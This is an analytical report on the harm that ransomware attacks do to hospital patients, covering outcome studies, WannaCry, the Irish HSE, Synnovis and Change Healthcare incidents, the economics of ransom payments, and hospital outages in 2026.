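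Inpatient admissions at nearby hospitals did not change significantly. Abouk suggested in Healthcare Brew's *Study: When one hospital is hacked, others are hurt too* (2024) that this may be because attacked hospitals often postpone procedures while they recover, so patients wait instead of going elsewhere. However, McGlave and colleagues' working paper, which used Medicare data, found that the fall in admissions at attacked hospitals came entirely from unplanned ones, and that neighbouring hospitals took in many of those patients. Seventeen hospitals may be too few to reveal a modest rise in admissions.

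According to the working paper, only about 4 per cent of US hospitals suffered a ransomware attack between 2016 and 2021, but a quarter of regional hospital markets contained at least one attacked hospital. Total emergency visits in an affected region did not fall, so neighbouring hospitals must have absorbed almost everyone the attacked hospital could not treat.

Abouk and Powell did not study patients' health outcomes. They also left out one attack that caused no disruption, which they note may make their results modestly overstate the effect of an average attack.

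### Deaths at neighbouring hospitals

The Medicare study is the only one of these that measured deaths at neighbouring hospitals across the country. McGlave and colleagues studied these hospitals with the same design they used for attacked ones, and tried three definitions of a neighbour. The usual death rate was about 4 per cent under each definition. The intervals below are calculated from the standard errors in the published appendix.

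| Neighbouring hospitals | Change in deaths (percentage points) | Standard error | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same referral region | +0.13 | 0.15 | −0.16 to +0.42 |
| In the same, smaller health service area | +0.18 | 0.23 | −0.27 to +0.63 |
| Nearest to the attacked hospital | +0.03 | 0.46 | −0.87 to +0.93 |

None of these estimates differs significantly from zero. The first and most precise makes it unlikely that the death rate rose by more than about 0.4 points, a tenth above its usual level. The corresponding estimate for patients in attacked hospitals was 1.27 points, so the average patient in a neighbouring hospital faces much less danger from an attack than a patient in the attacked one.

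However, a referral region can contain many hospitals, and most of them may receive few diverted patients. Suppose a fifth of a region's patients are in hospitals that take nearly all the overflow, and the death rate there rises by 2 percentage points. The average rise across the region would be 0.4 points, which the study could easily miss.

The estimate for the nearest hospitals should avoid this problem, but it is too imprecise to help much. With a standard error of 0.46, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise of about 1.3 points, which would make the nearest hospitals about as dangerous as the attacked ones. UC San Diego's hospitals, less than a mile from Scripps, belong in this group, and the Medicare data provide little evidence on whether such hospitals suffer a moderate rise in deaths.

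The two studies also looked at different people. The Medicare estimates cover patients who were already in a neighbouring hospital on the day the attack began. They would not include a man whose heart stopped at home ten days later and who went to UC San Diego because Scripps was diverting ambulances. The working paper separately tested patients admitted to neighbouring hospitals in the first week, and again found no rise in deaths. That test could include diverted patients, but it would miss anyone who died in the emergency department before admission. In San Diego, doctors never restarted the hearts of 10 of the 22 patients who arrested outside hospital during the attack. Many of the San Diego patients were probably also too young for Medicare, since the average age of all the cardiac arrest patients in that period was 62.

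Even if the cardiac arrest result is real, it would barely change a hospital's overall death rate. If the 22 patients had survived as often as those in the other two periods, nine would have left hospital alive instead of four. Five extra deaths would raise the death rate among the 1,722 people admitted from the emergency departments that month by 0.3 percentage points, an increase that the Medicare study does not rule out. An attack could greatly harm a few patients with the most urgent conditions while the death rate among everyone else stayed the same.

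Even a small increase in risk at neighbouring hospitals can add many deaths because those hospitals treat so many patients. Scripps treated about a quarter of the region's inpatients, so for every 1,000 people in its hospitals there were roughly 3,000 in others. A 1.27 percentage point rise in deaths among the 1,000 Scripps patients would mean about 13 more deaths. The best estimate for neighbouring hospitals, a rise of 0.13 points, would add about four deaths among their 3,000 patients. The top of the interval, 0.42 points, would add about 13 and double the total, while a rise of zero would add none. Counting only deaths inside attacked hospitals could therefore miss up to half of the additional inpatient deaths in a region like San Diego. The share could be larger if several hospital systems were disabled at the same time, leaving fewer hospitals to take their patients.

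## WannaCry, Ireland and Synnovis: attacks that disrupted many hospitals at once

In San Diego, patients who could not go to Scripps could still go to hospitals whose computers worked. Going elsewhere is harder when an attack disrupts many hospitals, or a service that many hospitals share. This happened with WannaCry in England in 2017, and with the attacks on Ireland's public health service in 2021 and the London laboratory company Synnovis in 2024.

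### WannaCry, 2017

WannaCry was ransomware that spread from one computer to the next by itself, so nobody had to choose each victim. It broke out around the world on Friday 12 May 2017. The National Health Service (NHS) in England was among the organisations hit hardest, although the attackers had not targeted it. Officials learned of the attack at 1 pm and had declared a major incident by 4 pm. That evening a security researcher found a way to stop WannaCry spreading.

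By then it had affected more than 600 organisations and infected 34 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and some other services. Infected trusts were locked out of their records and some devices, including MRI scanners. Dozens of other trusts were not infected but still had disruption, because they shared systems with an infected organisation or because of their own precautions. Five trusts diverted ambulances, including the one that runs the Royal London Hospital, a main trauma centre for the capital.

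*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared infected trusts with uninfected ones, using national hospital records from April to June 2017. It used a difference-in-differences analysis, as the Medicare researchers did. In the week of the attack, infected trusts admitted about 6 per cent fewer patients a day than expected. Planned admissions fell by 9 per cent and emergency admissions by 4 per cent. Visits to accident and emergency (A&E) departments fell by 6 per cent and were still slightly low a week later.

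The infected trusts also cancelled about 13,500 more outpatient appointments than they normally would have. Across the NHS, at least 139 cancelled appointments were for people with an urgent referral for possible cancer. Ghafur and colleagues valued the infected hospitals' lost work at £5.9 million. The health department estimated a much higher £19 million in lost output, plus £73.5 million for computer support and repairs, but it assumed that the attack disrupted 1 per cent of all NHS services.

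The study found no change in deaths, but it counted only deaths in A&E. English A&E departments recorded 310 deaths in the week of the attack, slightly below the average of about 324 a week for those three months. The estimated difference between infected and uninfected trusts was zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.1 fewer to 0.1 more deaths per trust per day. The average trust had only 0.3 such deaths a day, so the interval is wide enough to include a rise of about a third. The Medicare study found a rise of about that size among patients already on the wards, whose deaths the English study did not count.

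Ghafur and colleagues suggest several reasons why deaths might really not have risen. The attack stopped spreading within a day. News reports told patients which hospitals to avoid, and the uninfected hospitals had room for them, so total admissions in England barely changed. Hospitals under stress also tend to move senior staff to emergency care, which may be why an earlier study found no rise in deaths during the 2016 strikes by junior doctors. The early end of the attack seems the most important reason, because another week would have put much more strain on both the staff and the neighbouring hospitals. No NHS organisation reported any harm to patients to the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, but staff normally report such harm by computer, and the computers at infected trusts were down.

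One later result seems to contradict this. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a multi-year study of English hospitals, found that trusts affected by WannaCry had a mortality index 7.3 points higher in 2017. Such an index compares a hospital's deaths with the number expected for its patients, with the expected level usually set at 100. On that scale, 7.3 points over a year would equal nearly four ordinary weeks of deaths, far more than a week of disruption could plausibly have caused. More likely, the trusts with weak computer systems had other problems too.

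### Ireland, 2021

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services, with 54 acute hospitals and about 4,000 sites. Early on 14 May 2021, criminals who had already copied patient data locked many of its systems and demanded almost $20 million. The HSE refused to pay and shut down its whole national network, including the undamaged systems.

The official review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), reports that 31 of the 54 hospitals cancelled at least some services that morning. Emergency care continued, and the ambulance service was unaffected. Hospitals could still take X-rays, but they could not look up old images or send new ones to each other. One surgeon phoned a family doctor to ask where a surgery patient was, unaware that the patient had already had the operation.

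Six days into the attack, the criminals released the key that unlocked the files, without payment. Even with the key, the HSE had unlocked only 47 per cent of its servers a month after the attack, and it needed 130 days to unlock them all. PwC concluded that without the key the recovery would very probably have taken considerably longer and that the HSE would have lost a lot of data. The length of the downtime therefore depended partly on the attackers' decision to release the key, which had nothing to do with how well the hospitals had prepared.

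PwC also judged that the attackers had used fairly well-known techniques, and that a more sophisticated attack could have affected patients far more severely, for example by destroying data on a large scale. If AI gave ordinary criminals that sophistication, it could make attacks more severe as well as more likely to succeed.

Beaumont Hospital in Dublin and the Department of Health kept the attackers from locking most of their systems. Both had monitoring that detected the intrusion, and both acted before the ransomware could spread widely, according to *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, the state auditor. The HSE also had warnings but did not investigate them as an attack. Active defenders made a difference, but they could not protect Beaumont's patients from the loss of national systems. The radiotherapy centre on the hospital's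 campus had to stop treatment, as did the other public centres.

#### Interrupted cancer treatment

Radiotherapy provides the most detailed evidence of how the Irish attack affected patients. A course is many small doses given over several weeks, and for some cancers, including those of the head and neck, prolonging the course is known to give worse results. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* (Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues, 2022) reports that the attack interrupted treatment for 513 people at all five public centres. The centres could not tell who these people were, so staff asked patients through the national media to ring in, asked them how many doses they had received, and searched confidential waste bins for notes.

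| Centres | Gap for the most urgent patients (working days) | Gap for the next most urgent (working days) |
|---|---|---|
| St Luke's network, Dublin (three centres) | 1 to 3 | 3 to 6 |
| Galway | Median 6 (range 4 to 9) | Median 8 (range 7 to 8) |
| Cork | Median 6 (range 6 to 17) | Median 10 (range 6 to 13) |

The gaps would have been longer without private clinics, whose computers were not on the public network. In January 2021 the HSE had signed an agreement with private hospitals to take patients if COVID-19 filled its own, and it quickly adapted this agreement to the attack. Every transferred patient needed a new scan and a new treatment plan. By 30 May all five public centres were treating patients again. They ran six days a week to catch up, and many patients needed only one extra dose to make up for the gap. Flavin and colleagues measured the delay but do not report how many tumours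 came back, so any effect on survival is unknown.

*Dealing with digital paralysis* (Keogh and colleagues, 2024), a closer study of Cork University Hospital, describes disruption well beyond radiotherapy. Capacity fell by 90 per cent in imaging and in the laboratory that examines blood cells, and by 75 per cent in the laboratory that does chemical tests. Reports on tissue samples, which doctors need to diagnose most cancers, took 15 days instead of 7. The hospital cleared the last of its backlogs 210 days after the attack. Cork stopped cancer surgery on the first day, whereas Flavin and colleagues write that the most urgent cancer operations in Ireland went ahead as planned. Both may be true if Cork stopped only briefly or postponed only operations that could wait.

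#### Hip fractures and the missing total

One Irish study did measure an injury, pressure ulcers (bed sores) in hip fracture patients. McCarthy and colleagues, as summarised by Straw and colleagues, found that the share of these patients who developed ulcers in hospital rose from 2.1 per cent before the attack to 3.1 per cent after it. Pressure ulcers are a reasonable measure because good nursing prevents many of them, and nurses had much more paperwork during the downtime. But according to The Journal's *Three quarters of hip fracture patients received surgery within 48 hours* (2024), the national figure was 3 per cent in 2022 and 4 per cent in 2023, long after the computers had come back. Something else probably raised the rate, and the attack may have contributed little or nothing.

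Nobody has totalled the harm to Irish patients. PwC found too little data to isolate the effect on care, partly because paper records were backlogged and COVID-19 was disrupting the same hospitals. A year later, the Comptroller and Auditor General found that the long-term effect was still undetermined and that some clinical data were permanently lost. The financial costs are better known. The HSE spent €51 million responding to the attack in 2021, excluding staff time and the costs of independently run hospitals, and it expected to need almost €657 million over seven years to improve its security.

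### Synnovis, 2024

Synnovis runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. In early June 2024 ransomware locked its computers, which slowed blood tests for its customers. The disruption lasted for months. Two hospital trusts, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas', postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to Digital Health News' *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider*.

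Some effects reached well beyond London. A hospital that can't quickly match blood to a patient has to use type O, which most people can safely receive. Straw and colleagues cite an urgent NHS appeal for blood donors after the attack and reports of a national shortage that delayed life-saving operations. The attackers also stole data, and the extent of the theft took years to emerge. Scroxton (2026) reported in *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward* that, as late as June 2026, an NHS trust in Essex confirmed that the stolen files included data on its patients.

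Unlike the Irish health service, the NHS carried out a formal review of harm. It covered three hospital trusts, family doctors in six London boroughs and two mental health trusts, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning. Straw and colleagues reported 170 incidents of harm, with causes including cancelled transfusions and operations. Patient Safety Learning gives a higher figure, "nearly 200 patients", perhaps because it counts patients rather than incidents. Both figures are probably too low, since harm from a late diagnosis may not show for years, and staff may not then connect it with the attack.

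#### How investigators linked a death to the attack

King's College Hospital disclosed in June 2025, a year after the attack, that one of the harmed patients had died unexpectedly. The trust's routine review of the patient's care found several factors that contributed to the death, according to the statement in The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient’s death, says Britain’s NHS*. One was "a long wait for a blood test result", which the investigators traced to the attack.

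This was the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death, according to Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025). Newspaper reports and court cases had covered earlier deaths, including those of a woman in Germany and a baby in the United States.

The finding is strong evidence that the delay played a part, because investigators could follow one patient's care step by step. It does not show that the patient would have lived if the result had come on time. The trust did not name the other factors in its statement, so outsiders can't judge how much the delay mattered.

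An investigation of this kind can find a single death, which would be too few to show up in a statistical study, but it finds only deaths that somebody thinks to investigate. If an attack slightly raises the risk for a ward full of very ill people, the extra deaths may surprise nobody. The Medicare study estimated about 70 deaths from attacks on American hospitals but could not identify which patients died because of them. The one confirmed death from the Synnovis attack is therefore a minimum, and the true number could be several.

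### Duration, substitutes and reach

| | WannaCry, 2017 | Ireland, 2021 | Synnovis, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 34 infected trusts, over 600 organisations affected | National health service with 54 acute hospitals | One laboratory company serving several hospital trusts and family doctors in six boroughs |
| Duration | Spread stopped within a day, about a week of disruption | 130 days to unlock all servers | Months |
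| Substitutes | Uninfected hospitals nearby | Private hospitals, paper records | Slower testing |
| Care cancelled or interrupted | 13,500 outpatient appointments | Some services at 31 hospitals on the first day, radiotherapy for 513 people | 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 procedures |
| Measured harm | No change found in A&E deaths | No total | About 170 incidents, one confirmed death |

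WannaCry affected more organisations than the other two attacks, but less harm from it has been documented. Its 13,500 cancelled appointments average about 400 per infected trust, whereas the two trusts that relied most on Synnovis each postponed about 5,000. Most of that difference is probably because the Synnovis disruption lasted longer. A hospital can postpone a week of routine appointments and catch up, but after two months some patients who were not urgent at the start will have become urgent.

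The length of an outage matters less if patients can get the same care elsewhere. Irish radiotherapy patients are the clearest example. Their treatment was interrupted for far less time than the public network was down, because private clinics that did not share the HSE's computers could help. A nearby public hospital would have been much less useful, since it had lost the same national systems. For planning, the distance to the nearest hospital therefore matters less than the distance to the nearest one that does not depend on the systems under attack.

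An attack that reaches many hospitals does harm mainly by removing these substitutes. WannaCry infected many trusts, but they were scattered among a larger number that still worked. The Irish and London attacks each disabled something that a whole area shared. In London, the attackers had to break into only one company to do this. In the formula for yearly harm, such an attack counts as one success with very high severity.

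The figures in the table's last row are hard to compare because harm was assessed differently after each attack. After Synnovis, the NHS reviewed individual cases for harm and found it. After WannaCry, researchers had only routine statistics, and in Ireland the pandemic obscured almost all of the attack's effects. A similar case review in Ireland might well have found more than 170 incidents, because the attack affected the whole country.

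### The 2026 review of harm to patients

The review by Straw and colleagues, published in September 2026, is the most complete attempt to gather such evidence. They searched five databases for case studies published since 2004, narrowed 16,829 results down to 59 studies from 13 countries, and drew 132 distinct harms from them. They then searched 3,408 health forums on Reddit for the names of known attacks. Clinicians read the 779 resulting posts and kept the 184 that described harm, bringing the total to 316. A public dataset called CIPHER (Cyberattack Impacts, Patient Harms & Emergency Response) lists every harm with its source, a quotation and the medical specialty.

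Published studies dealt most often with emergency care, surgery and cancer, while the Reddit posts had more about psychiatry, neurology and childbirth. Many posts came from people at home who could not get their usual medicines, such as patients with migraine or chronic pain, and hospital statistics would miss most of these people.

Straw and colleagues identify two groups at particular risk. The first is patients who need immediate treatment, such as those with a stroke, cardiac arrest or major injury. The strongest numbers in the review, including the San Diego cardiac arrest results, concern this group. The second is people who depend on digital systems to stay well and can decline quickly without them, including many patients with cancer or diabetes. Suppose an attack cuts off a man with diabetes from his glucose readings. His blood sugar climbs for several days until he needs emergency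 treatment, and he arrives at a hospital whose laboratory has been shut down by the same attack. The attack has then caused his emergency and made it harder to treat, and it has given the hospital an extra patient while its systems are down.

The researchers did not combine the results into one estimate because the studies did not measure roughly the same effect. Some reported survival rates, some counted cancelled appointments, and 40 of the 59 were qualitative accounts of what staff saw and did. Even an average of the few studies that measured deaths would not describe any real group of patients, because they looked at different people: American inpatients over 65 for the most part, cardiac arrest patients in San Diego, and people who died in English A&E departments.

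For the same reason, the figure of 316 can't measure severity. The posts behind it include one from a woman who had gone two days without contraceptive pills and another alleging the death of a newborn baby. Many harms are surely missing too, and some staff wrote that they had been discouraged from reporting problems.

The review also includes a study by Zhao and colleagues that found no difference in patient numbers, severity of injuries, length of stay or deaths between years with and without a ransomware attack at an American trauma hospital. Straw and colleagues suggest that these usual measures may be too crude to pick up the harms in their catalogue. That is plausible for a missed cancer screening or a week without asthma medicine, which would not appear in any of the four. The explanation is less convincing for deaths, which a severe attack on a trauma hospital should increase. A single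 hospital may have had too few patients for a rise to show, or its staff may have coped.

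## Change Healthcare and the criminal market: what has driven the number of attacks

Less than four months before the Synnovis attack, criminals disrupted hospitals across the United States by locking the systems of one company, Change Healthcare, which handles transactions between hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. The events leading up to that attack are also relevant to how often attacks happen, because they changed whom the criminals were willing to attack without making them better at hacking.

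### ALPHV lifts its ban on hospitals

ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, was a Russia-based group that rented its ransomware to affiliates. It had attacked more than 1,000 victims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Prolific ALPHV/Blackcat Ransomware Variant*. In December 2023 the FBI announced that it had infiltrated the group and seized its website, and it offered more than 500 victims a tool to unlock their files. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that ALPHV briefly took the site back and told affiliates that those who stayed would keep 90 per cent of each ransom and could attack almost anyone, including hospitals and nuclear power plants.

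The offer makes sense if ALPHV feared losing its affiliates to rival groups. It was more generous than the 80–85 per cent that Qilin paid in 2025. Lifting the ban on attacking hospitals probably did ALPHV little harm, because such a ban mainly helps a group avoid police attention, which ALPHV already had.

Affiliates seem to have accepted. In a joint warning about the group in February 2024, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the US health department (HHS) said that health care was the most common sector among the nearly 70 victims ALPHV had exposed since mid-December, probably in response to the message. That is plausible, but the FBI's action may also have scared off the more cautious affiliates, and those who remained might then have attacked more hospitals even without permission.

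On 21 February 2024, ALPHV's ransomware disabled large parts of Change Healthcare. The company paid a ransom, and the group vanished with the money.

The AHA surveyed all US hospitals about the effects of the attack, and nearly 1,000 answered between 9 and 12 March. *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals' Finances* (AHA, 2024) reports the results. Hospitals could not check patients' insurance or send claims in the usual way, and the workarounds took a lot of staff time. Of the hospitals that answered, 94 per cent reported financial effects and 74 per cent reported effects on direct patient care, such as longer waits for insurers to authorise treatment that patients needed. An effect on care could be anything from an extra telephone call to a missed treatment, so the 74 per cent figure is a poor guide to how many patients came to harm.

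More than 80 per cent of the hospitals in the survey reported cash-flow problems, and nearly 60 per cent of those said they were missing $1 million or more in revenue a day. These hospitals, about 480 or almost half of all that answered, were together missing at least $480 million a day. Much of this money was probably late rather than lost, since hospitals could still submit their claims later. The hospitals in most trouble also had the most reason to answer, so the percentages may be too high for hospitals in general.

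### What police action changed

US and British police disrupted LockBit, another leading group, in the same month. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) shows how payments changed that year. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, takes its figures from the reports that banks and other financial firms file on suspicious transactions. The averages in the last row are calculated from its totals.

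| | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 1,512 | 1,476 | −2% |
| Total payments | $1.1 billion | $734 million | −33% |
| Median payment | $175,000 | $155,257 | −11% |
| Average payment per incident | $730,000 | $500,000 | −32% |

The average payment fell much more than the median, so most of the drop came from the largest payments. ALPHV and LockBit, the two highest-earning groups in FinCEN's data, took in about $395 million and $252 million over three years, so their decline could explain much of the drop. The FBI has also helped victims avoid paying by giving out thousands of decryption keys since 2022, which it estimates saved them more than $800 million. But we can't tell from the timing alone whether police action caused the fall, because victims may have had other reasons to refuse to pay.

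The number of attacks probably did not fall. Ransomware complaints to the FBI rose by 9 per cent in 2024. FinCEN's count is a poor guide to the number of attacks because nearly all of its reports concern victims who paid or tried to pay.

LockBit came back after the police action but never recovered. It named fewer victims in each quarter of 2026 and dropped out of the ten most active groups, according to *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026). Researchers think its affiliates had moved to rival groups and saw no reason to return. Other attackers now work without any group. Coveware, an incident-response firm that helps victims recover and negotiate with attackers, reports in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that these lone attackers accounted for 17 per cent of cases in the second quarter of 2026, more than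 any named group. Their share fell to 6 per cent in the next quarter.

Police can therefore ruin a group without stopping the people who carried out its attacks. The police action against ALPHV may even have made things worse for hospitals in the short term.

### More groups and more named victims

Pogorelec, citing the security company Check Point, reports that 117 ransomware groups named at least one victim in the third quarter of 2026, up from 91 in the previous quarter. Of the 117, 42 had never named one before. Check Point counted a record 2,830 victims that quarter. The ten most active groups accounted for 49 per cent of victims, down from 71 per cent at the start of the year.

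Two other companies counted nearly as many. Comparitech found 2,627 (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*), and GuidePoint Security found 2,760 (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*). In Comparitech's data, attacks on health care rose by 39 per cent from the previous quarter, compared with 27 per cent for all attacks. Attacks on finance and technology rose by 70 per cent or more, so criminals do not seem to have singled out health care.

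The three companies' totals agree because they all count names on the criminals' websites, where groups threaten to publish stolen data. These lists are unreliable. Victims had confirmed only 247 of Comparitech's 2,627 attacks, and one group seems to have posted a batch of old cases in July. The lists also omit some real victims, because groups often remove those that pay.

The lists omit victims who pay, which can distort the trend. Suppose criminals attack 100 companies, 50 pay, and the other 50 are listed. If the criminals attack another 100 the next year and only 20 pay, 80 are listed. The number of named victims has risen by 60 per cent, although the number of attacks has not changed. A fall in the share of victims who pay could explain some of the 75 per cent rise that GuidePoint found over the past year.

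But attacks probably did increase. Ransomware cases that clients reported to Beazley Security, or that it investigated, rose by about 38 per cent in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Beazley Finds Ransomware Cases Rose 38% as Exposed Services Were Targeted* (2026). That count depends on who Beazley's clients are, but not on what criminals choose to publish.

The yearly number of attacks on health care is much less certain. The FBI counted 460 for 2025, the federal breach register lists 61 for 2024, and FinCEN found 389 incidents over three years. The FBI relies on complaints, the register on reported data breaches, and FinCEN on payments. None of them counts every successful attack, and their figures differ too much to show a trend over several years.

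### Fewer victims pay

Total ransom payments have stopped growing. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, identified about $820 million in payments for 2025, compared with $892 million for 2024. The 2025 total may reach $900 million as Chainalysis identifies more payments. Claimed attacks rose by 50 per cent in 2025, so even at $900 million, criminals earned about a third less per claimed attack than in 2024.

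The falling share of victims who pay ransoms is the main driver of the number of attacks, but estimates of that share vary widely. Coveware published its latest figures in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), and the security company Sophos (2026) surveyed victims.

| Source | Victims counted | Period | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Victims worldwide | 2025 | 28% |
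| Coveware | Its own cases | Third quarter of 2026 | Just over 20% |
| Coveware | Its own cases of data theft alone | Second quarter of 2026 | 15% |
| GuidePoint | 29 negotiations for clients | Third quarter of 2026 | Just under 21% |
| Sophos | Surveyed victims whose data attackers had locked | 2026 | 48% |

Incident-response firms have data only on the victims who hire them. GuidePoint notes that its cases tend to be severe and that many of its clients have insurance, which can affect the decision to pay. A clinic that pays a small ransom without outside help would not appear in GuidePoint's figures or Coveware's. GuidePoint's sample is also tiny. About six of its clients paid, compared with nine out of 18 a year earlier.

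The Sophos figure is higher because it covers only victims whose data was locked, which happened in 56 per cent of the attacks in its survey. If no other victims paid, about 27 per cent of all the attacks ended in a payment, which is close to the Chainalysis figure. The gap between 48 per cent and 15 per cent matters for hospitals because it suggests that criminals are much more likely to get paid when they lock systems than when they only steal data.

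### What limits the number of attacks

An attack is worth an affiliate's while if

**share of victims who pay × average ransom × affiliate's share > cost of the attack**

An attack takes the affiliate's time and puts him at risk of arrest, and he has to pay for access to the victim and for laundering the money. In the third quarter of 2025, half of GuidePoint's clients paid, and the average payment was $240,000. A year later, 21 per cent paid, and the average was $321,000. If the affiliate keeps 80 per cent, his expected income per victim fell from $96,000 to about $53,000. These are severe cases, so typical payments are probably lower.

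Victims' refusal to pay should have made some attacks unprofitable, yet the number of attacks seems to have grown. Attacks may have become cheaper to carry out, or they may have been so profitable before that affiliates could lose almost half their income and still make money. Refusals to pay have so far limited criminals' earnings much more than the number of attacks.

The group Clop steals data from many organisations at once, at little cost per victim. Its first such campaign, in 2021, hit more than 100 organisations. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) reports that about a quarter paid and that Clop probably earned tens of millions of dollars. In its latest campaign, Clop had named about 71 victims by late September 2026, and GuidePoint has not confirmed any payments. Clop has kept running these campaigns despite poor returns.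 GuidePoint thinks the latest victims had little reason to pay because the stolen files were mostly engineering documents, which carry less legal risk than personal data. A hospital whose patient records are stolen may have more reason to pay.

Access to victims probably limits attacks, at least for a time. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* found that payments to access brokers tend to jump about 30 days before ransom payments and the number of named victims do. New access could be allowing more attacks, but the same pattern would appear if affiliates had already decided to attack more and bought access to do it. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that the group Akira reached record attack numbers in July and August 2025, when it found a new way into many companies. This case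 is clearer because a sudden increase in skilled affiliates is a less likely explanation.

In 2023, skilled hackers were scarce enough that ALPHV offered them 90 per cent of each ransom to keep them. GuidePoint doubts that attackers' effort still limits the number of attacks, because AI agents do part of the work. But Coveware describes locking a whole network as costly and labour-intensive, and reports that groups avoid that work by only stealing data. Labour may therefore limit the number of outages more than the number of attacks. If AI took over the work of locking systems, groups would save less by only stealing data.

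There is less reason to think that laundering limits the number of attacks. Criminals collected about $1.1 billion in ransoms in 2023, nearly all of it in bitcoin, so they could probably launder more than they now receive. Negotiation could slow down an attacker with a hundred victims at once, but there is little evidence for this.

Some criminals fear the police more than others. In 2026 Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old suspected of links to the group ShinyHunters, and a European operation against another group, KillSec, led to three arrests, including that of a 16-year-old. Most of the gangs that attack American hospitals are foreign and mainly Russian-speaking, according to AHA (2026), and US police can't easily arrest them. An FBI official quoted by The Record could not think of anything criminals now treat as off limits.

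### Would cheaper attacks mean more attacks on hospitals?

As attacks become cheaper, GuidePoint expects them to reach organisations that were once too small or obscure to be worth a person's time. Many clinics and rural hospitals fit that description. Small organisations are also easier victims. In the Sophos survey, those with 100 to 250 employees stopped 34 per cent of attacks before the attackers could lock data or demand money, compared with 46 per cent at organisations with 3,001 to 5,000 employees. Small ransoms can still be worthwhile for attackers. Akira makes low demands of many mid-sized companies, and an above-average share of them pay.

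One reason to doubt that disruptive attacks on hospitals will increase is that the total victims pay has not grown. If more criminals compete for the same money, each earns less, and eventually some should give up. Cheaper attacks might also fall mainly on other industries, as the faster growth of attacks on finance and technology suggests, or involve only data theft, which leaves hospital computers running. Coveware reported in July 2026 that fewer of its cases were reaching the stage where attackers lock or disrupt systems.

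The evidence on the number of attacks better supports the first view. Criminals claimed about 50% more attacks in 2025 even though they earned much less per claimed attack, which is hard to explain if falling income quickly drives them out. The evidence on outages is more evenly balanced, and the recent preference for data theft may not last. Because so few victims now pay to keep stolen data private, Coveware expects some groups to return to simpler tactics with more predictable results. If that means locking systems, hospitals would be attractive targets because they can't go long without their computers.

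## The hospital outages of 2026 and the data on preparedness

Hospital outages continued in late 2026, even though criminals increasingly preferred data theft. That November, computers failed at a small hospital in New Hampshire and at the largest hospital in Guadeloupe, a French island in the Caribbean, and both had to postpone treatment.

### Two outages in November 2026

Monadnock Community Hospital, a 25-bed hospital in Peterborough, New Hampshire, detected network problems on the afternoon of Sunday 8 November, and by Monday morning ambulances were taking patients elsewhere. *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* (Topping, 2026) reports that on Wednesday the emergency department was open, surgeons were still performing emergency operations and minor procedures, and doctors' offices were keeping their appointments. The hospital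 had cancelled major elective surgery and put elective scans and laboratory tests on hold.

Monadnock Community Hospital at first reported only a server outage. On 16 November it disclosed a "cyber incident", which federal law enforcement is investigating, according to McLaughlin (2026), in *Monadnock Community Hospital continues fight to restore systems*. It planned to restore cancelled services by 30 November but missed that date. On 1 December it announced that it had restored several smaller internal programs but could not say when the rest would follow. On 3 December ambulances were still going to other hospitals, 24 days after diversion began, according to EMS1's *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (2026). The hospital has not publicly called the incident ransomware, so the case is better evidence about long outages than about their causes.

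Diversion brought more patients within days to Cheshire Medical Center in Keene, roughly 20 miles away. Cheshire asked ambulance crews to use hospitals in Manchester or Concord when they could, and in December it was still asking them to take noncritical patients elsewhere when that was safe. The loss of one 25-bed hospital burdened a neighbour for over three weeks, whereas the overflow in San Diego had come from four large hospitals.

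The cause is clearer in Guadeloupe. On the evening of Saturday 21 November, computers and telephones stopped working at the University Hospital, which serves an island of about 380,000 people. Staff suspected a technical fault until they found that attackers had encrypted the hospital's databases, according to *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital* (Antoniuk, 2026). On 23 November, the hospital's managers said they had received no ransom demand and would not pay one. The next day, France's national cybersecurity agency said the attack appeared to involve ransomware. As of 25 November, it was unclear who the attackers were or whether they had stolen any data.

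The hospital cancelled some operations, consultations and scans until at least 27 November. It suspended radiotherapy over safety concerns and cancelled the chemotherapy sessions due on 23 November, but emergency care, dialysis and urgent heart procedures continued. Couriers carried papers between departments, and the hospital asked patients to bring printed copies of their own records. Managers expected recovery to take several days, though such forecasts should be treated with caution because Monadnock's recovery took longer than it had predicted.

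Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le CHU de Guadeloupe victime d'une « cyberattaque de grande ampleur »* reports that the attack came while the hospital was moving to a new site. Managers told reporters that the new building's computers have stronger protection and that the disruption was easier to handle there. This would be useful evidence that better security limits harm, but so far the managers are the only source for it.

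Two other French institutions disclosed attacks in the same week. Bordeaux University Hospital reported an intrusion that did not disrupt care, and the National Cancer Institute lost personal information and temporarily lost the use of two websites. French health care had at least three attacks that week, but only one is known to have stopped treatment.

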